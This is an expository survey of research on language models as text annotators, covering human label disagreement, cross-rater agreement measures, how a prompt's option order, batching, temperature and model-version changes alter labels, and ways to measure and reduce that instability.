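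Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement mostly reflects stable individual differences, but their figures suggest more of a mixture. The variance was 1.16 for how strict the reviewers were and 0.94 for differences between items, while affinities between particular pairs added only 0.23. These estimates are rough because there were only four annotators. The researchers also warn that two people may agree consistently because they share a bad shortcut, so a stable pattern doesn't prove that both sides have a good reason for their labels.

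### One label or a distribution

Machine learning researchers have traditionally assumed that each item has one true label. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes the common practice of removing disagreement from data before using it. Researchers may take a majority vote, drop the disputed items, or settle each dispute through discussion or an expert's ruling (adjudication). The alternative is to keep everyone's labels and treat their distribution as the ground truth.

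The main argument for using a distribution of labels is that much disagreement isn't error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error. Forcing a single label on the rest would discard information about what people prefer.

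Even an average rating can hide disagreement among raters. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment about laws on women's bodies that four men and four women rated for offensiveness.

| | Not offensive at all | 2 | 3 | 4 | Very offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both groups have an average of 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the men's ratings are close together and the women's are spread across the scale. To compare such distributions, Occhipinti and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average number of steps that ratings have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here the distance is 1 and the largest possible distance is 4, so the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. With only eight people, the difference between men and women could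 easily be due to chance, but the example shows that groups with the same average can have different distributions.

The case for adjudication is strongest when the codebook defines the right answer. If the codebook defines affect as the speaker's own feelings, a student who labels someone else's feelings as affect has made a mistake, and keeping that label in a distribution preserves the mistake. Many uses also require a decision even when the labels split 60/40, as when a moderator has to leave a post up or take it down.

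Estimating a distribution also takes more annotators than most projects can afford. If 60% of readers favour one label and 40% another, three randomly chosen readers will all give the same label 28% of the time, and the item will look undisputed. Projects that adjudicate should still store the original labels, because the distribution can't be recovered from the final ones.

### How a 60/40 item limits accuracy

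Suppose 60% of readers would label a sentence as judgement and 40% as appreciation. If a dataset keeps only the majority label, it will record "judgement", just as it would if every reader agreed, and people who later use the dataset won't be able to tell that the label is disputed.

Real projects ask only a few people, so the stored label also depends on who took part. A labeller does best by always choosing "judgement". The table shows how often that answer would match the reference label on sentences like this one.

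| Reference label | Highest expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person's label | 60% |
| Majority of 3 people | 65% |
| Majority of 5 people | 68% |
| Majority of 101 people | 98% |

If people split 60/40 on 30% of the sentences in a dataset and agree on the rest, the highest expected accuracy against the majority label of three annotators is 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 65%, or about 89%. A model that scores 89% can't do better except by luck, but a reader who doesn't know about the limit may think that it gets one sentence in nine wrong. The alternative annotator test is fairer in this respect, because it compares the model with people who face the same limit. A larger panel raises the limit, but 40% of readers would still reject the label on each disputed sentence.

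### Comparing agreement between and within groups

Cross-rater reliability takes account of how much people disagree among themselves. It starts from the chance-corrected agreement between members of two groups, such as people and models, and divides it by the agreement within each group:

normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(kappa among people × kappa among models)

If all three kappas are 0.5, the result is 1, which means that people and models disagree with each other no more than the members of each group disagree among themselves. An ordinary kappa of 0.5 on its own would have made the models look mediocre.

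In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) applied the measure to about 39,000 English and Spanish posts that three people and three small models had labelled for hate speech. Agreement among the people was 0.50 to 0.78, depending on the dataset, while agreement among the models was only 0.17 to 0.24. The normalised cross-kappa was 0.36 to 0.41, which the researchers took as evidence that the models partly capture human labelling patterns.

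That reading is too generous. For the Spanish posts, the formula implies a cross-kappa of about 0.14, which rises to 0.36 largely because the models agreed so poorly with one another. If they had agreed as well as the people did, the same cross-kappa would have risen only to 0.18. A study that uses the measure should therefore report all three kappas. The Appraisal study couldn't have used it to compare models with experts, because its only expert was one senior researcher, and agreement among experts can't be calculated from one person.

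Piot and colleagues also found that labels with low agreement can still rank classifiers correctly. Rankings based on labels from the best model, Mistral Nemo, had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those based on human labels. But the researchers created the classifiers artificially by flipping random shares of the human labels, so nearly any labeller that does better than chance would rank them well. Real classifiers make systematic errors, and a model may share some of them.

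### Estimating what a group thinks

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, argue that a model can estimate a group's collective view better than a few of the group's own members can. They asked models to estimate percentages, such as the share of women who would consider an online comment toxic. They calculated the true share for each of 120 comments from the labels of about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people. Other people, who had not seen those labels, also estimated the percentages.

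For all three groups, a single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than one person's estimate. For women, it was about as accurate as the average of labels from three to five women.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because a few yes/no labels give a poor estimate of a percentage. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, one woman's answer suggests either 0% or 100%. The expected squared error for the average of k women is

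0.6 × 0.4 / k

For four women this is 0.06, so the typical error is √0.06, or about 24 percentage points. A model that guesses anything from 36% to 84% will do at least as well.

A large enough group of women would be more accurate than the model. With 24 women the typical error is 10 points, and it keeps shrinking as the group grows. Repeating the model's estimate helps much less, because its answers hardly vary and most of its error is bias, a tendency to guess too high or too low. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend models mainly when the group is broad, when there is money for only a few labels per item, or when the available annotators come from outside the group.

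The models tended to do worse on narrower groups, but not always. In a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot conversations, all 16 models became less accurate as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black and Latino women. For several models, however, the error fell when the group narrowed from Gen Z to Gen Z men with little education.

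A model can also come close to each group's percentage without predicting which comments the groups rate differently. The researchers asked people and models which comments men and non-binary people would rate differently. Non-binary and male participants' estimates correlated at 0.31 with the true differences, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for three of the larger reasoning models. People and the best models did about equally well at predicting differences between women and men.

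Asking a model to reason first sometimes made its estimates worse. For a comment that included the words "MEN ARE TRASH", Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and estimated that 42% of them would find it toxic, when 89% did. The model had started judging whether the comment met a definition instead of predicting how people would react to it.

These results concern only averages for toxicity and safety. They don't show that a model could estimate what share of an audience would hear judgement in a TED talk, though the method would be easy to try.

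### Whose views the models reproduce

When the prompt doesn't specify whose view to take, a model's labels are closer to some people's than to others'. Occhipinti and colleagues compared the predicted ratings of 23 models with those of 971 annotators who had rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments or the politeness of emails. The models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators, and about equally close to men's and women's.

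On the similarity scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.047 for models trained to follow instructions, the kind researchers normally use for labelling, and 0.089 for the versions without that training. A gap of 0.047 is like moving almost a fifth of the ratings by one step. All the models saw the answer options in a fixed order, which can shift ratings (the next section covers this), but the researchers found no sign of that here.

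Telling the instruction-trained models to answer as a member of a particular group helped little on average, because it moved the ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. The harm was greatest for offensiveness, and it grew when the prompt combined two characteristics, such as race and gender. Each text had only about six ratings, so the distribution of ratings for any one group was rough, but the researchers report that the pattern held up under two checks for whether this roughness had caused it.

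A model may also give a label that no annotator chose. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) calls this a ghost prediction and measures how often it happens with four small models on four content moderation datasets. The larger models were more confident than the smaller ones when they made such predictions, so a researcher can't rely on high confidence to screen them out. But the measure depends on the number of annotators. In a dataset with about 32 annotators per text, the annotators together chose 92% of the available labels on average, which left few for a ghost prediction. In one dataset with about six per text, the figure was 51%, and a seventh annotator might have chosen some of the remaining labels.

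Amin and colleagues also found larger errors for Black than for White annotators, which is consistent with Occhipinti and colleagues' results. But the two studies asked the models for different things. Estimating what percentage of a group would object is probably easier than answering as one of its members, and Amin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models describe a range of opinions better than they simulate it. A researcher who needs a small group's view could ask a model for the percentage, but would still need labels from enough members of that group to check it.

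## Movie reviews: labels that change with the order of the options

A prompt has to list the possible labels in some order, and that order shouldn't affect the answer. Survey researchers have long known that the order of options can affect people's answers, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* draws the parallel with language models. Position bias is a change in the label caused only by the order or place of something in the prompt.

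Most of the early evidence of order effects came from multiple-choice questions, where models favoured certain positions or letters, and from models choosing the better of two answers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested whether order also affects recent models when they rate text on a scale. Ten models from seven companies labelled 200 sentences from movie reviews in five categories, from "very negative" to "very positive". Each prompt also contained 25 labelled examples, five per category.

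### Three ways to rearrange a prompt

In the normal prompt, 1 stood for "very negative" and 5 for "very positive". One test reversed this scale, and the researchers renumbered the examples to match. If a model answers 4 for the test sentence "Everywhere the camera looks there is something worth seeing" with the normal prompt, it should answer 2 with the reversed one. If it answers 4 again, its label has changed from positive to negative.

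Another test kept the numbers and reordered the examples, for instance from most negative to most positive or the reverse. The last test placed the examples before the sentence to be labelled, after it, or half on each side.

The flip rate is the share of sentences whose label changes between prompts. Reversing the numbers involves two prompts. The other tests involve more, and a sentence counts as flipped if its label differs on any of them, so their flip rates tend to be higher.

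| Model | Numbers reversed | Examples reordered | Examples moved | Same prompt twice* | Numbers reversed* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0% | 24.0% | 22.5% | 5.0% | 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.5% | 18.0% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 18.0% | 32.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 19.5% | 24.5% | 20.0% | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 10.0% | 13.5% | 4.5% | 13.0% |
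| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% | 13.0% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 30.5% | 34.0% | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.5% | 33.0% | 39.4% | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.0% | 12.0% | 17.5% | 13.5% | 15.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.5% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 7.5% | 9.5% |

*At temperature 0.7. The other columns are at temperature zero.

The flip rates at temperature zero ranged from 8.5% to 61.5%. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate when the numbers were reversed but changed almost a third of its labels when the examples were moved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst on that test, and putting the examples after the sentence cut its accuracy by 26 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the steadiest overall, with no rate above 14%.

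### Separating position from noise

Some labels would have changed anyway, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time (the next section covers this). Wang and colleagues therefore counted, at temperature 0.7, how many labels changed between two runs of the normal prompt and how many changed between a normal run and a reversed run. Reversing the numbers changed clearly more labels than repeating the prompt for six of the ten models. The difference was clearest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where repeating the prompt changed none of the 200 labels and reversing the numbers changed 21.

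The difference could be due to chance for Qwen3.7-Plus, Grok 4.3 and both DeepSeek models. Wang and colleagues argue that these models have position bias too, because their labels also changed at temperature zero, where they assume there is no noise. That assumption is doubtful because models can vary even at settings meant to be deterministic, as *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), a study of reversed rating scales, points out. Wang and colleagues did not repeat any prompt at temperature zero to check. They also report that all 30 flip rates are significantly above zero, but with the kind of interval they used, a single flipped sentence would make a rate significant.

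*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* recommends measuring the excess over noise:

excess = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run

For Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0.7, this is 95.0% − 83.5%, or 11.5 points. For Grok 4.3 it is only 2 points.

### What a flip rate implies about errors

If a text has one correct label and a model gives it two different ones, at least one of them is wrong. So, across two orders,

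average error rate ≥ flip rate / 2

Suppose a company has a model rate the priority of 10,000 emails from 1 to 5, and reversing the scale changes 18% of the labels, as it did for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the movie reviews. Without any human labels, the company can tell that the two runs contain at least 1,800 wrong labels, an average of at least 900 per run. With three arrangements, the average error rate is at least a third of the flip rate, so Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a flip rate of 61.5%, had an average error rate of at least 20.5%.

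The true error rate may be much higher, because a model can give the same wrong label in both orders. For yes/no labels, Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, give the exact relation:

flip rate = error rate in order 1 + error rate in order 2 − 2 × share wrong in both

If a model labels the 10,000 emails as urgent or not urgent, gets 20% wrong in each order, and flips 18% of the labels, then 11% are wrong in both orders. Comparing the two orders can't reveal those 1,100 errors. An accuracy check can also miss the flips because, by the same formula, an error rate of 20% in each order is consistent with any flip rate from 0% to 40%.

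The minimum doesn't hold when a text has more than one acceptable label. If readers split 60/40 on a sentence, its label may flip from one reasonable option to another, but the order of the options then determines which one goes into the dataset.

### Settings that changed stability and accuracy

To find out what affects position bias, Wang and colleagues changed one setting at a time in Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights. They used five datasets covering movie reviews, Yelp business reviews, tweet sentiment, hate speech and offensive language. With the standard prompt, average accuracy was 55.6%, and reversing the numbers changed 12.7% of the labels. The table shows how each setting changed those two figures, in percentage points.

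| Change to the standard set-up | Accuracy | Flip rate, numbers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Three categories instead of five | +25.0 | −16.3 |
| Two categories instead of five | +43.9 | −17.3 |
| Words as labels ("neutral" instead of 3) | +1.3 | +59.5 |
| Codes as labels ("Option_3") | +6.5 | +0.5 |
| No list of what the numbers mean | −3.7 | +48.8 |
| No examples | +7.1 | +6.9 |
| Version of the model that reasons first | +3.1 | +9.4 |
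| Gemma 4 12B instead of Qwen3-8B | +13.4 | −7.0 |

Three changes improved accuracy and every measure of stability: using fewer categories, switching to Gemma 3 12B or Gemma 4 12B, and using three examples per category instead of five. The last raised accuracy by less than a point. The researchers tested fewer categories only on the two review datasets. Some of the gain from using fewer categories is automatic, because merging "positive" with "very positive" means that a switch between them no longer counts as a flip. The two-category version also left out neutral texts, which are probably among the hardest to label. Still, there is little reason to use five categories if a project only needs to know whether a review is positive.

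Using words as labels hardly affected accuracy but raised the flip rate to about 72%. This is strange, because "very positive" means the same thing wherever it appears in a list. Wang and colleagues say that the reversal also changed the examples' labels, but they don't print the reversed prompt for word labels. If they swapped the words in the examples, the prompt would have included glowing reviews labelled "very negative", and a model that correctly kept labelling such reviews positive would have counted as flipping. The 72% figure is therefore a weak reason to avoid word labels.

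The result for removing the list is easier to understand, because without the list only the examples showed that 5 now meant "very negative". A prompt should always state what each number means.

Small formatting changes also affected the results. Phrasing the instruction as a question lowered accuracy by 3.6 points and raised one of the flip rates for reordered examples by 20.5 points. Researchers cannot assume that settings tuned on one model will work on another. Wang and colleagues chose a combination of settings to minimise flips from reversed numbers in Qwen3-8B, and it lowered the rate in that model from 12.7% to 11.7%. The same combination raised the rate from 9.8% to 14.6% in Gemma 3 12B and from 13.6% to 17.1% in Ministral 3 8B.

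### Remedies that failed and one that worked

Two of the remedies that Wang and colleagues tried, Contextual Calibration and PriDe, are established methods from before 2025. Contextual Calibration replaces the text with "N/A", records the probability the model gives each label, and divides the probabilities for real texts by these values. PriDe estimates the model's preference for each position from a few texts, ten in this study, and divides the probabilities by that estimate. Contextual Calibration lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and raised the flip rate by 3.3 points. PriDe raised accuracy by 0.9 points and the flip rate by 0.7 points. Both methods assume that a model's preference for a position is equally strong for every text, which may be why they didn't help.

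Averaging the labels from the two orders lowered accuracy by about one point. It also hides the instability without removing it, because each review ends up with a single label and there is no flip rate to report. If a model labels a review "very positive" in one order and "very negative" in the other, the average is "neutral", even though the model gave that label in neither order.

The researchers also had the model compare texts instead of rating them. Comparing each text with every example, one pair at a time, took 50 calls per text on the five-category datasets. This lowered accuracy by 8.9 points and raised the flip rate by 27.8 points. Asking the model to insert the text into a ranked list of unlabelled examples lowered accuracy by 27.6 points.

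In the version that worked, which Wang and colleagues call listwise-compare, the model sees one labelled example from each category and picks the example closest to the new text. It does this with five different sets of examples, and the majority answer becomes the label. On the three datasets with more than two categories, the flip rate fell by 18.1 points and accuracy fell by 0.7. The original flip rate was 12.7% across all five datasets, so it was at most about 21% on these three, which means at most about 3% of labels still flipped.

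Listwise-compare needs five calls per text, or ten to check both orders, while ordinary rating needs one or two. But its prompts are shorter, because each contains five examples instead of 25. Part of the improvement may come from taking a majority of five answers, which was not done for ordinary rating. The results come from only one small model, so anyone planning to use the method should measure the flip rate again on their own model.

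### Hate speech and offensive language

Wang and colleagues report their results for hate speech and offensive language only as part of averages, but these averages limit how high the flip rate on those two yes/no datasets could have been when the numbers were reversed. Listwise-compare lowered the rate by 18.1 points on the other three datasets, so it must have been at least 18.1% there. Since the average over all five was 12.7%, the two yes/no datasets can't have averaged more than about 4.6%. This agrees with the finding that fewer categories make labels more stable.

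Graded scales for harmful language are less stable. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) tested five models on three rating tasks and found that changing a scale's format, range or sign moved roughly 20% of texts into a different category. Toxicity ratings were the most sensitive, particularly to negative numbers. Toxicity runs from none to a lot, so it is unclear what a score of −2 would mean. The paper recommends choosing numbers that fit the concept.

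Order can also push labels in one direction, which changes the measured share of hateful comments. *Rating the Raters* (2026) used several questions about each comment to measure how hateful it was. Reversing their order made most models less likely to rate comments as hateful.

Projects that request several labels in one answer face the same risk. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had models score stories and summaries on four or six criteria at once and varied the order of the criteria. In 58 of 60 combinations of model and criterion, the score depended significantly on the criterion's position in the list.

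### Several texts in one prompt

Putting many texts in one prompt saves money because the instructions are sent only once. But the model then labels most of the texts after reading the others and its own earlier labels. Xie and Alanwar tested how much this matters with 2,000 texts for each of three tasks: judging whether social media comments were harmful, grading short student answers and giving star ratings to reviews. They randomly divided the texts into batches of 25, then divided them again.

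One student wrote, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance." Qwen3-4B graded this correct on its own and in one batch, but partly correct in two other batches.

Across five small models, changing the batches altered 11% to 22% of the yes/no decisions on harm and grading. Trivial changes, such as renaming the items or rewording the instruction, altered at most 8.4%. In four larger models, changing the batches altered 6% to 15%. The small models changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of their decisions on whether a review deserved at least four stars.

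Checking accuracy would not have revealed most of this. On harm and grading, AUROC, which measures how well the small models' scores matched human labels (1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is a random one), changed by at most 0.033. But the totals could still change a lot. A small Gemma 4 model flagged 49% of comments as harmful when given them one at a time and 31% when given them in batches.

In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) argue for batching. They had eight commercial models label 3,962 of the tweets from Gilardi and colleagues' study. For six of the models, putting 100 tweets in each prompt instead of one changed accuracy by at most two points and cut the token cost to less than a fifth. For two small GPT-5 models, accuracy fell by 27 to 36 points in the largest batches. They conclude that batches of 25 to 100 are safe for most current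 models.

The two studies are compatible. Pipal and colleagues measured accuracy using a single order for the tweets, so they couldn't see how many individual labels would change in another order. Their advice is reasonable for labels that will only train a classifier, but riskier when each label decides something, such as whether a comment stays up or a student gets a mark.

Voting is expensive and only partly fixes the problem. Xie and Alanwar had the small models label every batch in nine orders and took the majority, but 52% to 60% of the flips remained, partly because voting doesn't change which texts share a batch. They recommend labelling ambiguous texts one at a time and putting the instructions first, so that the provider can store and reuse them. On recent models, Anthropic and OpenAI charge a tenth or less of the normal price for reused instructions, provided the instructions are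 long enough.

Asking a model directly for a total is worse. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 15 models prompts with 2,000 short texts, 1,100 with one label and 900 with another, and asked which label was more common. The texts were easy to label individually, but every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 points between the best and worst order. Accuracy was generally highest when the texts with the majority label came first. Of the 222 reasoning traces they read behind wrong answers, 72% mainly covered texts from the beginning and typically stopped within the first 200. Labeling each text separately and counting the labels with a program is safer.

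### Choosing between two texts

Researchers often have a model choose the better of two texts, and its position bias can be extreme. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two first names they preferred, in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the name listed first 82% of the time, while the other four did so 51% to 57% of the time. But when Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it favored the second position. In 795 pairs it chose the same position after the order was reversed, and in 794 of those it chose the second. A correction for position bias fitted to one task could therefore make the labels worse on another.

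The order of the answers often affects newer and larger models less. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. But a small gap doesn't guarantee stable choices. If a model picks whichever answer comes first in 10% of pairs and whichever comes second in another 10%, the gap is zero but a fifth of its choices depend on the order.

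*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports a small order effect in one comparison using GPT-5.5, which is newer than the OpenAI model that Wang and colleagues tested. GPT-5.5's preference for answers with citations differed by 2.7 points between the two orders.

The type of question probably explains much of this variation. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), models chose which of two texts was easier to read, and most of the inconsistent choices involved texts of similar difficulty. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), models compared chatbot answers containing advertisements. Swapping the order of the answers changed 31% of verdicts on average across eight models, and at least 24% for every model.

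The usual precaution is to run each comparison in both orders and count contradictory choices as no preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that this also weakens real preferences. It estimates that about 88% of one Gemma model's choices simply followed the first position, so few of that model's choices would still count as preferences.

### Checking labels in two orders

A project can measure its own flip rate by labeling a random sample of perhaps 500 texts three times, twice with the normal prompt and once with the options reversed. If the prompt includes examples or several questions, the project can test their order in separate runs. With 500 texts and a flip rate of 18%, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points.

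Researchers should report how often labels change when the options are reordered, alongside how often they change when the same prompt is repeated. They should also report the share of texts that get each label in each order, which shows whether the changes shift the totals or cancel out.

If the flip rate is too high for the intended use, the next step is to label the whole collection in both orders, which doubles the cost, and have people label the unstable texts blind. In the example with 10,000 emails and yes/no labels, people would read 1,800 emails. Correcting those would remove 900 of the 2,000 errors in each run and leave the 1,100 that were wrong in both. People should also label a few hundred randomly chosen stable emails to estimate how many errors remain.

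When 1,800 is too many to check, people can start with the flips that affect a decision. In Xie and Alanwar's star ratings, new batches changed the number of stars for 16% to 21% of reviews, but most of these changes didn't cross the four-star line.

A model's confidence can help find unstable texts, but it can't replace the second run. Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, rearranged the options for a small classifier called Laya. Its answers changed on 54% of the questions in the least confident third and 8% in the most confident third. But in Xie and Alanwar's harm and grading tasks, new batches changed 6% to 21% of the decisions that a model had made with high confidence when given the text alone.

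## Earnings calls: labels that change between runs and model versions

Labels can change even when the prompt stays the same. Brunner (2026), in *LLMs for Reliable and Robust Emotion Annotations in Financial Corpora*, examined this with earnings calls, in which a company's executives present its latest results and answer analysts' questions. GPT-4o first summarised the prepared remarks. It then labelled the emotion in each utterance and wrote an explanation, with the summary included in the prompt.

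These emotion labels have no accepted correct answer, because reasonable listeners can hear different emotions in the same remark. Brunner therefore measured whether GPT-4o gave an utterance the same label each time. Brunner tested ten configurations, which differed in temperature and in whether the prompt included acoustic information about the speaker's voice. At low temperatures, the labels were stable and the explanations stayed close to the text.

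The explanations added little as an automatic check. Within a configuration, labels agreed only somewhat more often when the explanations were also consistent. Explanations are more useful when a person reads them. Fang and colleagues, for example, read their model's explanations and noticed that it was giving students credit for measurable goals.

Graduate students with expertise in the field also compared the systems' output. They slightly preferred the low-temperature system, but the order in which they saw the options could explain that. They had no reliable preference between prompts with and without the acoustic information. Even a clear preference would only have shown which output the students found more convincing, and they could be convinced by a label that was wrong about the executive.

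### How a low temperature makes labels stable

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If a word has probability p at temperature 1, then at temperature T the model picks it with probability

p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all possible words)

Suppose an executive is worried, but at temperature 1 the model gives "neutral" a probability of 60% and "worried" 40%.

| Temperature | Chance of "neutral" | Chance that two runs agree |
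|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 57% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 97% |

Lowering the temperature makes the labels far more stable but doesn't make the model better at detecting worry. For this remark, it raises the error rate from 60% to 98%.

*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) gives an example of stable but poor labels. Gemma 4 labelled political advertising three times, with F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. Even such similar scores don't guarantee that the model made the same mistakes each time, so researchers should also count how many labels changed between runs.

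The lowest temperature doesn't always give the most accurate labels. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 Pro's accuracy improved modestly as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. But at 1.5, both of DeepSeek's runs failed completely, and another model, GLM-5.1, gave no usable answer for 28 of 345 items.

Some variation is worth keeping because it can point to difficult texts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, seven models labelled each text ten times at temperature 1. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that human coders disagreed on and 11% of those they agreed on. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 6% and 1%. Qwen's label changes were a useful warning, but they missed 94% of the texts that the coders disagreed on.

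### Variation at temperature zero

At temperature zero, a model should always pick the most probable word, but repeated runs can still differ. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) used a model to judge research questions in astronomy. When the same set-up was rerun at temperature zero, the labels matched 93% to 97% of the time.

One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different result. When two words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the output depended on how many requests were processed together and on the number and version of the chips. In models that reason before answering, a small early difference could lead to a different chain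 of reasoning.

*Randomness in large language models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026) lists two further causes: unannounced updates by the provider, and "expert routing", in which a model sends each piece of text through only some of its components. The paper concludes that researchers generally can't reproduce labels exactly with a company's hosted model.

Repeating a prompt ten times in an afternoon measures this kind of noise, but not changes over months. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), a human expert annotated each of several ancient myths three times, with five weeks to ten months between attempts, while the models repeated the task almost immediately. The paper treats the results as different kinds of reliability. A model's near-perfect agreement with itself on one day is therefore no evidence that it will be more consistent than a person over a year.

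Label drift is a change over time in how the same category is applied. It can happen because the provider changes the model, the researchers change the category, or the texts change.

### When the provider changes the model

Chen, Zaharia and Zou queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found that each model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code very differently in the two months. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated the models.

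Timoneda and Vallejo Vera report that Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) tested labelling directly by rerunning the same tasks with the same model over several months, and found enough variation to affect the statistical significance of later results. The language models varied more between rounds than crowd workers did, except for a Llama model run on the researchers' own hardware, which varied less. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the comparison set several different models against a single pool of workers, which would naturally vary less. The objection to the comparison with people is fair, but it doesn't account for the changes within one model.

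Changes between versions can be much larger than this noise. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had models rate submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, from 1 to 4, and counted a 3 or 4 as a vote to accept. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share accepted fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Opus 5.5, released in September. It fell by 53 points between two versions of Gemini on 60 papers. When Guo reran the same version on a sample of 24 papers, at most five verdicts changed.

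On that smaller sample, Opus 4.6 accepted 82% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%, compared with 31% of the human reviews. Guo then changed the prompt to say that about 30% of submissions are accepted and that roughly the top 30% should get a 3 or 4. With the new prompt, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 still accepted 12%.

The two versions agreed more about which papers were stronger. Their estimates of each paper's rank among all submissions had a correlation of 0.73 on 57 papers. A version change would therefore affect a researcher's results less if they use such scores only to rank texts than if they use a fixed cut-off, such as treating every email with a priority of 4 or 5 as important.

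Much of the change came from what the models wrote about the papers. Guo removed the scores from the written reviews and had each Opus version rate both versions' criticisms. Opus 5.5's criticisms alone lowered the share accepted by 35 percentage points. After another model rewrote both sets of criticisms in neutral language, Opus 5.5's listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6's listed 12. That model also checked the criticisms against the papers' text and found support for 83% of Opus 5.5's and 87% of Opus 4.6's. So Opus 5.5 wasn't simply inventing faults, but that doesn't show which version's verdicts are better. Guo plans to compare the scores with the conference's decisions on 16 December 2026.

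A model can also change under the same name. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models act as venture investors and kept the startup's pitch the same, varying only the founder's gender, origin and university. Only one of the four models tested in September 2025 was still available under its old name a year later. That model still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk by about a fifth. Providers had promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, but gave less than they promised in both cases that Facchini could check.

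It is hard to prove from outside that a provider has changed a model without announcing it. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured how a GPT-4o evaluator affected other AI agents' preferences. The effect was strong in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight repeats in June, although the researchers had requested the same dated version. They call a silent update "the only plausible explanation". But a fault in the software that reads the model's answers could also produce eight zeros, and ruling that out would require the stored answers.

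Switching to another company's model can change labels too. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* gave three leading models the same rules for rating how exposed occupations are to AI. The highest average rating was 3.6 times the lowest.

### When the researchers change the category

Shankar and colleagues (2024) called this "criteria drift". People in their study needed criteria to grade a model's outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria.

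Such changes are often improvements. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) defined ways AI systems fail to check their engineering code, and used a model's pilot labels to find which definitions were unclear. The model could use an "other" category to flag failures that no definition covered. The researchers reviewed those cases, revised the definitions and used the level of agreement to decide when to stop.

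Mixing labels from before and after a revision of the labelling rules can create a false trend in a dataset. Suppose researchers label an email archive in date order and decide halfway through that automatic reminders no longer count as urgent. Urgent email will appear to decline even if nothing changed in the company. Relabelling the first half under the final rules solves this and takes little work with a model. People also have to review the human labels used for checking, because a correctly labelled reminder would count as an error against the old ones.

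*Between the Commits* (2026), a study of instructions given to AI programmers, refined its codebook over three rounds. It then excluded the 166 instructions the researchers had seen during those rounds, so that the rules would not be tested on the cases that shaped them. On the other 512, it reported a kappa of 0.81 between two models.

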